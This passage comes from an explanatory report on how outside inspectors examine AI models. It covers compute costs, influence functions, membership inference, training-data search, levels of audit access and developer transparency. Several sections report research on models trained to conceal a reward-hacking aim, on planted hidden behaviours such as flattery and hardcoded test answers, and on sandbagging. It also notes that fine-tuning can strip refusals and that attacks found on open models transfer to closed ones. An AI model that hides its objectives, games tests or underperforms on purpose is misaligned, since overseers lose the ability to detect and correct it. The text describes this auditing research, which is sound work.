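She could also discard the activations and run the model again whenever she needs them. A model does roughly two operations per active weight for each token, so running a billion tokens through Mistral Large 4 takes about $10^{20}$ operations. Eight accelerators, each sustaining $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second, would finish in about nine hours. Storing the activations is worthwhile mainly for someone training many autoencoders on them.

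Google DeepMind did this for Gemma Scope, whose main release has more than 400 autoencoders. Google DeepMind (2024) reported saving about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations. Training the autoencoders took roughly $6\times10^{22}$ operations, which is about 15 percent of the computing used to train Gemma 2 9B, a language model with nine billion weights, and more than a fifth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. One accelerator at the speed above would take about five years to do this training.

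The autoencoders themselves can be large. With a million features and 8,192 activations, the encoder and decoder together have about 16 billion weights, more than many language models. For McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the multi-layer tools were harder still. A cross-layer transcoder has a separate set of weights for each pair of an earlier layer and the same or a later one, so a model with $n$ layers needs

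$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

sets. That makes 351 for 26 layers and 1,953 for 62. McDougall and colleagues wrote software that skips inactive features, which kept the arithmetic roughly proportional to the number of layers. But they still had to split the weights across many devices, and they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest of their five language models, with 270 million and one billion weights. For the larger ones they covered several layers together only with a related tool limited to four layers. An outsider who wants a full attribution graph of the 27-billion-weight model therefore has to use the single-layer transcoders, which give more cluttered graphs, or pay for the training.

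### What a training document contributed

Suppose a novelist wants to know whether her book affected how a model writes. The direct way to find out is to train the model again without the book and compare the two versions. According to The Straits Times' *France’s Mistral unveils ‘Le Chonk’, its latest model in sovereign AI push*, Mistral built Large 4 on 4,000 NVIDIA chips over two months. Repeating that run would take about 5.8 million chip-hours and cost about $17 million, at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. Checking 1,000 books one at a time would cost about $17 billion.

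Even then she might misread the comparison. The order of the examples also affects the finished weights, so she would need several runs with the book and several without it. She could also find no effect because other texts in the data quote the book at length.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the model's loss on an example $z$, a number that measures how badly it predicts that example, and let $\theta^*$ be the finished weights. Koh and Liang brought the method from statistics to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the influence of a training example $z$ on a query $z'$ as

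$$I(z,z')=\nabla_\theta L(\theta^*,z')^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta^*,z).$$

The last factor is the slope of the loss on $z$ with respect to each weight, which shows which way $z$ pulled the weights during training. $H$ is the Hessian, a table of how the slope of the average training loss changes as the weights change. Its inverse converts the pull into an estimate of how far the weights would move if $z$ were removed. The first factor converts that movement into a change in the query's loss. With $n$ training examples, removing $z$ should raise the query's loss by about $I/n$.

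A model with one weight illustrates the steps. Let the loss on a number $z$ be $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$, so that training sets $\theta$ to the average of the data. Suppose 100 numbers average 3, one of them is 13, and the query is 4. The slopes are 3 − 4 = −1 for the query and 3 − 13 = −10 for the training example 13, and the Hessian is 1. The influence is therefore 10, and dividing by the 100 numbers gives a predicted rise of 0.10 in the query's loss if the 13 is removed. Retraining without the 13 gives an average of 2.899 and raises the query's loss from 0.5 to 0.606, which is close to the predicted rise.

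A real network's Hessian is far too big to calculate. It has an entry for every pair of weights, so the Hessian of even the smallest GPT-2, with about 124 million weights, has $1.5\times10^{16}$ entries, which would take up 31 petabytes at two bytes each. For Mistral Large 4, the slopes for a single training example would fill 2.1 terabytes. Researchers therefore compress the slopes and approximate the Hessian. The crudest method, GradSim, ignores curvature and measures how similar the two sets of slopes are. TrackStar estimates the curvature from how the compressed slopes vary together. K-FAC replaces each layer's Hessian with a product of two much smaller tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces a trillion entries to two million.

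The formula also relies on assumptions that usually don't hold for neural networks. It requires the finished weights to be at a minimum of the loss, with the loss curving upward in every direction. Developers normally stop training before the weights reach such a point, and the loss may be flat or curve downward in some directions. Where it is flat, the inverse would involve dividing by zero. Researchers can fix this by adding a little curvature in every direction, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Bae and others showing that, with such fixes, the formula no longer estimates the effect of leaving the example out.

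### Testing influence estimates by retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues tested the estimates on models small enough to retrain. They used four points of English grammar, such as the agreement in "the boy hurt himself", and a set of facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. For each grammatical point, they trained one model on the full data and another on the same data without the sentences in which their filter found that feature. For the facts, they removed the sentences that linked the two names and, for less common names, also those that mentioned only one of them. They kept the test questions that only the model trained on the full data answered correctly, since the removed sentences had evidently made the difference. Then they ranked a sample of the training sentences by estimated influence and counted how many of the top ten were of the kind they had removed.

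The best method placed up to 86 percent of such sentences in the top ten for phrases like "there are few cars". The best results were no higher than 51 percent for word order in questions and for words like "anymore", which normally need a negative, and only 30 percent for reflexive pronouns. For facts, they were at most 35 percent with a general collection of texts and 26 percent with Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts. Sindlinger and colleagues also tried BM25, a standard keyword search formula that takes very little computing. It scored 100 percent for reflexive pronouns and matched the best influence method for questions, but did worse on the rest.

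A sentence outside the removed set can still have influenced the model, so these percentages may understate how well the methods work. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun but could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". The results for facts are harder to defend. When K-FAC ranked Wikipedia sentences, 66 percent of the top ten mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19 percent mentioned both. Some of these sentences were also among the 22 percent that had no verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame an adjustment that gives very short texts extra weight. Paying publishers according to such a ranking would partly reward these fragments.

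They ran each experiment with only one random starting point, and their largest network was GPT-2 medium, which is about 3,000 times smaller than Mistral Large 4. They also cite Ruis and colleagues, who used larger models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) lists four studies that found influence functions fragile or inaccurate on larger networks, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites others in which the estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting the data. An inspector can reasonably use influence scores to choose documents to read, but she would need to retrain the model or find other evidence to show that a document caused a particular output.

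### Running benchmarks

An inspector who only wants to measure a model's behaviour can rent access to it and pay by the token. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what this costs for three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), a set of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price, using data from April 2024 to November 2025.

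The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year. But the cost of running the best model at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the newest models were larger and wrote much longer chains of reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many, so the bill grows tenfold. An evaluator who spent $1,000 testing the best model one year might be able to test a model with the same score for $100 to $200 a year later, but testing the new best model would cost $3,000 to $18,000.

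The second trend is uncertain because only five to seven models per benchmark ever held the record in the data. For SWE-bench Verified, the first trend is uncertain too, and the figures are compatible with no fall in price. Some runs of that benchmark cost thousands of dollars, and OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task on one version of its o3 model in the first ARC-AGI puzzle test. The calculated costs are for a single run, but Epoch AI, which supplied the token counts, ran many of the tests 8 to 16 times to average out chance. A university group doing the same for ten models would pay at least 80 times the single-run price.

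Gundlach and colleagues say such costs have shifted evaluation toward private firms such as Artificial Analysis, which publish only some of what they learn. They ask evaluators to publish the cost of each result. This would help inspectors plan their own tests and tell whether a model had improved or its developer had simply spent more on each answer.

### The computing academics have

University researchers are among the people most likely to inspect a model without working for its developer. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Four GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold a model with 160 billion weights at two bytes per weight, but not Mistral Large 4, even in its 4-bit version. Sindlinger and colleagues' whole project took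 1,730 GPU-hours, including failed attempts, or about 18 days on four GPUs. Training the original Gemma Scope on four GPUs would take about 15 months.

Some universities have more. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) found an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users in 2024, or roughly one for every three users. Most were NVIDIA A100s, which have 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory. An individual can use eight or more GPUs when others are not using them. But four GPUs provide a shrinking share of the computing behind notable AI models, which has doubled about every five months according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* At that rate, it grows nearly 28-fold in two years.

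Researchers have worried about this gap since at least 2020, when Ahmed and Wahed wrote about it. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers using more computing tended to get more citations. The title of a 2026 study of leading conferences on language processing, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, emphasizes the opposite. Both papers concern how much attention research receives. Researchers with little hardware can write widely cited papers by choosing questions that suit it, even if nobody outside a company examines its largest model.

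### Smaller models, samples and compressed weights

An inspector with four GPUs can study a smaller model, take a sample, or compress the weights. Smaller models have become more useful because the price of reaching a given score has fallen so fast, but they may lack the behaviour she wants to study. In Sindlinger and colleagues' test of words like "anymore", a model trained on 68 million tokens picked the correct sentence in 34 percent of pairs, worse than guessing, while one trained on 5.6 billion did so in 86 percent. A small model could also make her overconfident in her tools. For reflexive pronouns, influence functions found the relevant sentences much more reliably in models trained on less text.

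Sampling saves the most when what an inspector is looking for is common. Running 100 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified would cost her a fifth as much as running them all. If the model solved 80 percent of them, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points, compared with about three and a half for 500 problems. That is enough to tell a good model from a poor one, but not to rank two models with similar scores. Storing activations for a million tokens takes 16 gigabytes per layer, compared with 16 terabytes for a billion tokens. However, a feature that appears once in ten million tokens would have only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in the smaller sample.

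Rare training documents are even easier to miss. Sindlinger and colleagues scored only five million sentences because scoring them all would have taken too much computing. If a sentence averages 25 tokens, that is about 2 percent of their largest collection. A passage that occurs once would have a 2 percent chance of being in such a sample, and a passage with 100 copies scattered through the data would have an 87 percent chance of appearing at least once. For the facts, they manually added to the sample every sentence they had removed. The novelist could do the same with her own book, but an inspector would need to know which document to suspect.

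Compressing a model's weights means rounding them, which can greatly change its response to a particular input even when average scores hardly change. Suppose a unit computes $\max(0,\;0.55x_1-0.45x_2)$, so its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 1. Rounding the weights to the nearest half gives 0.5 and −0.5, which reduces the activation to 0. If a rare harmful reply depended on that unit, the compressed model might never produce it. Real formats round more finely but still have drawbacks. vLLM's *Mistral-Large-3 Instruct Usage Guide* recommends the 4-bit version only for texts shorter than about 64,000 tokens, compared with 256,000 for the 8-bit version, which it also recommends for further training.

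Unsloth, a company that makes compressed models, has reduced Mistral Large 4 to 302 gigabytes at about two bits per weight and to 233 gigabytes at about one bit. The 2-bit file would just fit on four 80-gigabyte GPUs, with 18 gigabytes left for activations. Lautier found no public measurement of what this compression loses, so an inspector who finds nothing wrong with the 2-bit copy has learned little about the original. She can conclude more from the 4-bit version, because some companies will run that exact file for their customers.

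## Access to code, weights, training data and records

An inspector can examine only what the developer provides, however good her tools and hardware are. Someone who downloads a model's weights still lacks the training data and any record of how the developer trained the model. A customer who uses the same model through a website lacks the weights too.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) divides access into four kinds: black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box. Black-box access lets an auditor see only the system's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities from which a language model picks its next token. White-box access gives full access to the model's internals and, in this scheme, also lets the auditor fine-tune the model, meaning train it further. Outside-the-box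 access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as training data, source code, documentation and internal test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats the first three kinds as cumulative but keeps outside-the-box access separate, since an inspector can have a model's weights without its documents, or the reverse.

"Grey-box" has no settled meaning. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it describes the access of a company that runs somebody else's model and has the logs, the instructions given to the model and the record of its actions, but none of the model's internals. After an accident, that company could reconstruct what the model did, whereas an auditor who had only output probabilities could not. Listing what the inspector has is therefore clearer than calling the access "grey-box".

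| What the inspector has | What she can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether the system fails on the inputs she tries, and how often | Why it fails, and what it does with other inputs |
| Output probabilities | How close the system came to a different answer, and how likely a rare reply is | What inside the model produced those probabilities |
| Weights and activations | What information the model uses, and what it can do after further training | Which data it learned this from, and what the developer intended |
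| Training data | Whether a text was in the data, and how many times | Whether that text caused a particular output |
| Development records | What the developer chose, tested and knew, and when | Anything nobody wrote down, and whether the system behaves as the records claim |

Output probabilities can give an inspector information that the outputs alone do not. Suppose a bank's model gives one applicant a 51 percent probability of refusal and another 99 percent. If the software always returns the likelier answer, it refuses both, and an inspector who sees only the outputs cannot tell the two cases apart. If it picks answers at random according to their probabilities, the inspector could estimate those probabilities by running it many times. But a reply with a probability of one in a million would appear only about once in a million runs, whereas an inspector who can see the probabilities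 could calculate its chance from a single run.

### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that outside auditors need more than black-box access, which, as far as the public knew at the time, was mostly what the developers of leading models had given them. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They cannot study the parts of a system separately, so they may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking a language model to explain its decisions helps little, because the explanations often do not match how it reached those decisions.

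White-box access makes the search for failures much faster. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether changing one token in a 20-token prompt would make a model misbehave. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about two million possible changes, and if she can see only outputs, she has to try them one at a time. With the weights, she can calculate in one pass how sensitive the output is to each token and try only the most promising changes. The calculation is a rough guide for text, because one token cannot gradually turn into another. Even so, Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 came from running this kind of search on an open model and reusing the result.

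Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model normally doesn't show. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning on a few examples of compliance can almost entirely undo that training. An inspector who is allowed to fine-tune a copy can therefore find out what the model would do for someone who stole or modified it.

Casper and colleagues also argue that access to a model's internals can provide evidence that a fault is absent, which testing alone does poorly. Their example is a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor with black-box access can only search for cases of this and fail to find any. If a classifier could not predict from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model treats both alike. But a simple classifier may miss information that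 the network stores in a more complicated form, so its failure is weaker evidence than the example suggests.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box tests and calls them the minimum for an informative audit. They work on any kind of model and show how the system would behave in use. An inspector who has the weights but lacks the surrounding filters and instructions can't be sure of that behaviour. The paper does not settle when auditors need more than black-box tests. Public access may not be enough for a proper black-box test. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that the safeguards on a released model can hide its capabilities, and that query limits can leave evaluators with too few results for reliable statistics.

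### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025), researchers led by Anthropic gave a language model the aim of exploiting flaws in the software that scores answers during training. They first trained it on documents describing invented flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them and not to reveal the aim when asked. Gurnee's team later used the Jacobian lens to look for the same kind of hidden aim.

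Four teams who did not know the aim had three days to investigate the model. Three teams received its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send it prompts and did not find the aim. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to get around the model's training to conceal the aim. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had learned to hide its aim when speaking as the assistant, so it could reveal more when writing as the user.

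Four teams are too few to measure how much access helps. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with black-box access. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37 percent, because $0.37^3 \approx 0.05$. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so it is unclear which mattered more. All four teams examined the same model and knew they were looking for something. The experiment did show that people who had not trained the model could discover a concealed aim in a few days when they had the developer's materials.

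Marks and other researchers have since repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with an AI system in place of the human teams. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. An AI agent questioned each version, usually with one extra tool, then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

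With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The three best tools, none of which needed the weights, raised this to between 51.6 and 58 percent. They used a second AI model to write many varied openings or unfinished texts for the target model to continue. White-box tools helped less. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and then had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger kind, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

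This is weaker evidence against Casper and colleagues than it looks, because the black-box tools in the benchmark gave the agent more control than a customer normally has. The agent could write the beginning of the model's reply or give the model raw text without the usual chat format, neither of which an ordinary chat window allows. None of the tools let the agent search the training data, so the benchmark did not test the combination of access that the three successful human teams had.

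The agent also missed evidence from the white-box tools. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the code. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding. For another model, which was sceptical of AI regulation, the autoencoder raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, while two of the black-box tools raised it to 15.

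How easily an auditor finds a fault also depends on how openly it appears in the model's outputs. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a similar audit of medical models with planted biases. The agent found racial bias most often and age bias least often. When it used black-box tools, its success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model's outputs put the bias into words. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues gave a human team a different task, spotting models that deliberately underperformed in tests. The team could not do this reliably, even with access to the models' internals.

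### Searching the training data

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo language models as well as their weights. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches all the data for passages that match a model's reply word for word. The largest OLMo 2 model was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The search takes about four and a half seconds for an average reply.

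It is this fast because the developers built an index beforehand. The index lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find a phrase, the program looks at the middle of the list, works out which half would contain the phrase, and repeats this with that half. The number of steps for $N$ tokens is about

$$\log_2 N = \log_2(4.6\times10^{12}) \approx 42,$$

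compared with trillions for reading the data from start to finish. If the whole phrase is not in the data, the search still ends at the place where it would have been. One of the two neighbouring entries there shares the longest possible opening with the phrase. A single lookup from each word of the reply therefore finds the longest match that starts at that word.

The program discards matches contained in longer ones and keeps the most unusual of the rest, judged by how common their words are. It keeps up to 23 matches for a reply of 458 tokens, the average length in the developers' speed test. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them with BM25, the keyword formula that Sindlinger's team compared with influence functions.

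Liu and colleagues give three examples of what a user can learn from the search. When a model's answer included the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the search found the same words on web pages, and the user could check whether those pages were trustworthy. In a story in the style of Tolkien, the search matched "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits. In the third example, the model correctly solved a mathematics competition problem. One line of its answer, which calculated that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, appeared word for word in its training data. The model may have memorized that line, but one matching step does not show that it memorized the whole solution.

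A match does not show that a document caused the output, as Liu and colleagues point out, because the model could have learned the same phrase elsewhere or put it together from parts. Some of the documents are also only loosely relevant. Another AI model rated the top document's relevance to the conversation at an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3. A search that finds no match does not rule out influence, because the model may have paraphrased or translated its source.

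Even small edits can hide where code came from. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that occur in many programs. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than another method on a measure of how high the true source ranks.

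Despite these limits, a full search can show whether an exact text was in the training data. A novelist could learn in seconds whether the developer had used a particular page of her book. She would still need influence estimates or retraining to find out what the page contributed to the model, but she would know which documents to test.

### Guessing what was in the data

If the developer keeps the data secret, an inspector can try a membership test, which uses the model's behaviour to infer whether a text was in the training data. A simple version measures how well the model predicts the text. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens, the average loss is

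$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the earlier ones. A low loss suggests that the model has seen the text before. It may also mean that the text is easy to predict, as a standard legal notice would be.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several tests for whether a text was in a model's training data. They used models with 160 million to 12 billion weights whose training data was public, so they could check the results. In most settings the tests barely did better than guessing. One reason is that developers train on an enormous collection and go through it only a few times, so a single text has little effect on the model. Texts outside the data may also closely resemble texts inside it, which makes the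 two hard to tell apart. Where earlier tests had seemed to work, the two groups of texts often came from different periods, so a test could separate old texts from new ones without detecting whether they were in the training data.

A better test compares the model with reference models, some trained with the text and others without it. The inspector calculates how likely the observed loss is in each group:

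$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{trained with } x)}{p(\ell \mid \text{trained without } x)}.$$

Comparing a model's loss on a text with the losses of reference models trained with and without that text corrects for texts that are easy to predict. Suppose the losses follow a bell curve in each group, with an average of 1.9 for the reference models trained with the text, 2.0 for the others, and a standard deviation of 0.1 in both. If the model under investigation has a loss of 1.9, that result is about 1.65 times as likely if the model saw the text as if it didn't, which is only weak evidence that it did.

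In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used a strong membership inference attack on models with up to a billion weights. They explain that such attacks are hard to apply to large language models because training many reference models takes so much computing, while the weaker tests that avoid this training are unreliable. To train good reference models, an outsider also needs data much like the data that the developer is withholding.

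Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that tests for whether text was in a language model's training data can succeed, but only with several documents at once. Suppose texts from the training data score 0.1 standard deviations higher on average than other texts. Given one text of each kind, a test would pick the right one about 53 percent of the time. If the scores are independent, averaging over $n$ texts reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so with 1,000 texts the gap becomes $0.1\times\sqrt{1000}\approx 3.2$ standard deviations, which is easy to detect.

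Such a test could be used by a newspaper with thousands of articles, but not by a patient with one medical record. The novelist might have enough paragraphs. She would also need similar writing that the developer could not have used, such as unpublished chapters from the same years. If she compared the book with her newest work, she could repeat the mistake about dates that Duan and colleagues found.

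### What defence experts found in a DNA program

Access to source code mattered in a series of criminal cases in New York. The city's medical examiner's office had developed a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to analyse samples that contain DNA from several people. It calculated how much more likely the evidence would be if the defendant had contributed to the sample than if an unknown person had. It did this at a number of places on the DNA, called loci, and multiplied the results:

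$$LR = LR_1 \times LR_2 \times \dots \times LR_m.$$

The office used FST in more than 1,300 cases. For about five years, defence teams that asked for an expert to review the code were refused, even when they offered to keep the code confidential. In 2016, federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered the office to give the code to the defence in one case. The defence's expert, systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, found a function that the office had not disclosed. Under certain conditions, the function removed a locus from the calculation without notifying the user.

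Leaving out a locus can make a large difference to a defendant. If one locus has a ratio of 0.1 and the ratios at the others multiply to 500, the evidence is 50 times more likely if the defendant contributed than if he or she did not. Without that locus, the figure rises to 500. Removing a locus with a ratio above 1 would lower the figure and help the defendant. A lawyer who saw only the final number could not tell whether either had happened.

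Caproni later allowed the code to be published at the request of the news organization ProPublica, so other experts could run it. *The Right to Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews et al., 2019) tested it on samples from the office's validation study. The hidden function removed data in 104 of 439 samples, or about 24 percent, and tended to favor wrongly including people whose DNA was not in the sample. The office has defended the program, and the test does not show how many verdicts the function affected. But because the code is public, other experts can repeat the test, which they cannot do with Barr's analysis of the Toyota software.

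### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies tell the public about their models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company names its five largest sources of licensed data. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Training data and training compute were among the subjects the companies disclosed least about. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their data.

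The fall in the average score from 58 to about 40 exaggerates how much individual companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that its indicators were updated and several were made stricter. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advises caution for this reason. The new edition also added four companies. The published averages imply that these four scored about 22 on average and the other nine about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half the fall. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, published its training computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

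Companies that publish weights may disclose little else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all had open flagship models but averaged only 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. It also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, so full disclosure is possible, though rare. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a summary of Stanford's yearly AI Index, reports that few developers publish their training code and that remote access through an interface was the most common kind of release in 2025.

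The University of Exeter's *Scientists increasingly depend on ‘black-box’ tools they cannot control or fully understand* describes an August 2026 study of ecology and conservation, led by Ivan Jarić. Besides AI models, the study covers satellite products whose makers keep the processing secret, search engines whose algorithms change, and survey firms that reveal little about how they choose participants. Some makers of wildlife trackers supply processed locations but withhold the raw data. If a track shows an animal staying in one place, an ecologist may be unable to tell whether the animal rested there or the software discarded some of its movements.

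Jarić and colleagues recommend testing closed tools against open datasets and comparing several methods, which could reveal a faulty tracker without anyone seeing its code. They also advise scientists to record the version and settings of each tool, because a company may change a tool after a study is finished, and nobody could then repeat the analysis.

### Secrecy and missing records

In the Transparency Index, a company that refuses to share a record gets the same score as one that has no record to share. For example, one indicator requires a company to measure and disclose how far its training data overlaps with the tests it uses. No company disclosed this adequately, and the scores do not show whether any of them had measured it.

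A refusal to give access is easier to fix, because someone can reverse it. Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* describes nH Predict, a program that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after an illness or operation. According to a news investigation, managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of its predictions. The company resisted disclosure for years, until a federal court in Minnesota ordered it in March 2026 to hand over policies, training materials and other internal documents.

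Patients could have learned much of what they needed to know without the code. According to the lawsuit, the company reversed about nine in ten of the refusals that patients appealed, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. The reversals were a good reason to review a random sample of the other refusals, although fewer of those may have been wrong, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Cofone suggests asking what harm releasing each item would cause. Publishing source code might help a competitor, but the trade-secret defence for withholding an error rate is much weaker. A company can also show sensitive material to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

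A company cannot produce a record that was never saved, even under a court order. In the Oklahoma crash, restarting the Toyota's engine would have erased any trace of a memory error. An investigator who asks why an AI agent deleted a customer's files may need the instructions the agent had at the time, the documents it retrieved and a list of the actions it took. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* counts all of these as evidence a company may hold, but they exist only if the software saved them at the time. Running the model again may not reproduce what the agent did, because the instructions may have changed and the model's output may vary at random.

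Developers have to act before anything goes wrong to prevent missing records. They can decide what to save and for how long, and archive the training data and the order in which it was used in training. There are sometimes good reasons to delete records, since conversation logs contain private information. Afterward, investigators can reconstruct only part of what happened, by interviewing the people involved, looking for copies elsewhere, or running membership tests, which are a weak method.

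When an inspector is told "we can't provide that," the records may be withheld or may not exist, so the inspector should ask for a list of existing records before arguing about who may see them. Withheld records can also be lost during a dispute. If a company deletes its logs after 90 days and the argument about access lasts a year, the logs requested at the start will be permanently lost before it ends.

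### Do insiders understand the model any better?

One argument for worrying less about access is that a model's developers cannot interpret its weights either. On this view, an outsider with the same access would understand a complex model about as well as its developers do, so keeping a neural network secret withholds much less knowledge than keeping ordinary software secret.

Outsiders who have a model's weights can study them about as well as its developers can. Probes and autoencoders work the same way for anyone who can run them, and outsiders have found flaws in autoencoders that Google released. Cofone writes that even the engineers who built a system often cannot explain a particular output, but that they can still describe what data went in, how they tested the system and how often it made mistakes.

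Developers also know things from building a model, such as which versions failed, what they changed in response, and which behaviours they were trying to produce. Casper and colleagues note that finding the right settings for fine-tuning can take weeks or months, and the developer has usually done this already. In the Toyota investigation, NASA's engineers read the source code but were mistaken about the car's memory, an error that people at the company should have been able to correct. An outsider with the same files may therefore understand less than an insider unless she also has the records or can question the people who did the work.

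A fair test would give insiders and outsiders the same model, files and time, and ask both to find a behaviour that neither group had planted. The experiment by Marks and colleagues did not make this comparison, because the people who planted the hidden aim already knew what it was, and the teams who found it had the training data as well as the weights. Outsiders may have an advantage when insiders have stopped questioning their own work or have reasons to defend it. Adams, who had no part in writing FST, read the code and found the function that removed evidence.

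## Skilled people, and the automation of their work

The hidden function in New York's DNA program was discovered only because an expert read the code. Even with the code, good tools and a fast computer, an inspector has to decide where to look, work out what might be wrong there, and judge whether a tool's output supports her guess. Burrell's "technical illiteracy" describes people who cannot read code at all, but trained people also vary widely in how well they inspect it. AI systems can now do some of this work, though someone has to check their findings.

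### What an expert adds

A disassembler gave Contag's team readable instructions, but the team had to work out for themselves that pairs of curves marked the course of an emissions test. They needed this insight to write CurveDiff, the program that searched hundreds of firmware images for defeat devices.

Experts also save time by knowing what to ignore. If a static analyser produces 1,000 warnings and each takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all takes 250 hours. An expert who correctly dismisses 900 as harmless at a glance needs only 25 hours for the rest.

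Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, compared how people and AI agents examined two small binaries. The people mostly followed each program's structure from one function to the next and kept going back to functions they had already read. This fits earlier research describing reverse engineering as a cycle of exploring, forming a hypothesis and testing it. A function that looked routine at first can mean something different once the analyst suspects that the program is encrypting a password.

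### Thirty reviewers and the same code

*Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, describes an experiment in which 30 hired reviewers searched the code of a content management system (software for running a website) by hand for security flaws. The code had seven known flaws, and no reviewer found them all. The reviewers were not very effective overall and varied greatly in how well they did, but neither experience nor education predicted who would do well. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of the apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report possible flaws.

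An employer therefore can't rely on a CV to pick a good reviewer, but she can hire several. If each reviewer has a probability $p$ of finding a flaw and they work independently, the chance that at least one of $n$ reviewers finds it is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

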